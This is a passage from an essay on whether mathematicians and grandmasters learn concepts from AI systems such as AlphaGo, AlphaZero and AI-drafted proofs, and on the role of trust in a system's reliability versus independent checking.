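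It can also be hard to say who has borrowed an idea. *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026) uses a "negation trick" that Claude proposed while exploring other approaches to the problem. So far, Claude has also been the trick's main user. The human author chose the goals and directions, while Claude ran the searches, found a hand proof and drafted the text. Other AI agents then tried to refute every main claim without seeing the original reasoning.

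### Whether respect or belief in the system mattered

None of these studies measured respect, but the record suggests that respect isn't enough for learning a concept. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised the Go champion Lee Sedol with its 37th move in a game that it went on to win. The move is now famous as "move 37" and people still admire it, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that nobody yet understands the general concept behind it.

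People can also keep studying something for reasons that have little to do with respect for its source. Moshkovitz compared the Unique Games paper to the work of someone on psychedelics, but she kept reading it and expected to learn from "the aliens". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) responded to an earlier batch of OpenAI's proofs by saying how deeply he cared about the questions. A mathematician who has spent years on a question has a strong motive to read the answer, whether a person or an AI found it.

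Belief in the system's reliability probably helped more. A grandmaster might have dismissed the bishop's move to g5 as a waste if a weak club player had made it, but because AlphaZero chose it, looking for the point seemed worthwhile. The Unique Games proof also came with a version that Lean had accepted, which gave Moshkovitz a reason to keep going when parts of the paper made no sense to her. They only had to think that the move or the proof was likely to be good, not that the system *knew* anything.

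To test whether this belief matters, researchers could show two groups of grandmasters the same continuations, but tell one group that AlphaZero produced them and the other that a promising junior did. If the first group learned more, the belief would have helped them, but it would be necessary only if the second group learned nothing. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

Too much belief could also have done harm. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that the day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 because of sign errors. Other researchers preferred to check. Within days of OpenAI's preprint on the exponential time hypothesis, they were working through its arguments with Claude's help, and they had a separate copy of Claude review the draft of *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026).

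People let a machine determine what "likely" and "feature 4,217" cover, and they can do so while thinking that the machine knows nothing, though the terms are then about the machine. An answer can be likely by Gemini's standards even if Gemini knows nothing, and a model can't be wrong about which passages activate its own features.

All of these cases differ from "gloobish", which is supposed to be about the world and to remain useful even if people never learn to recognise the factor themselves. The grandmasters and mathematicians who made progress did so by learning to use an idea on their own, after which they no longer needed to defer. So these cases don't show whether a community would keep relying on a machine for a word like "gloobish", or whether people would have to believe that the machine knew more than they did.
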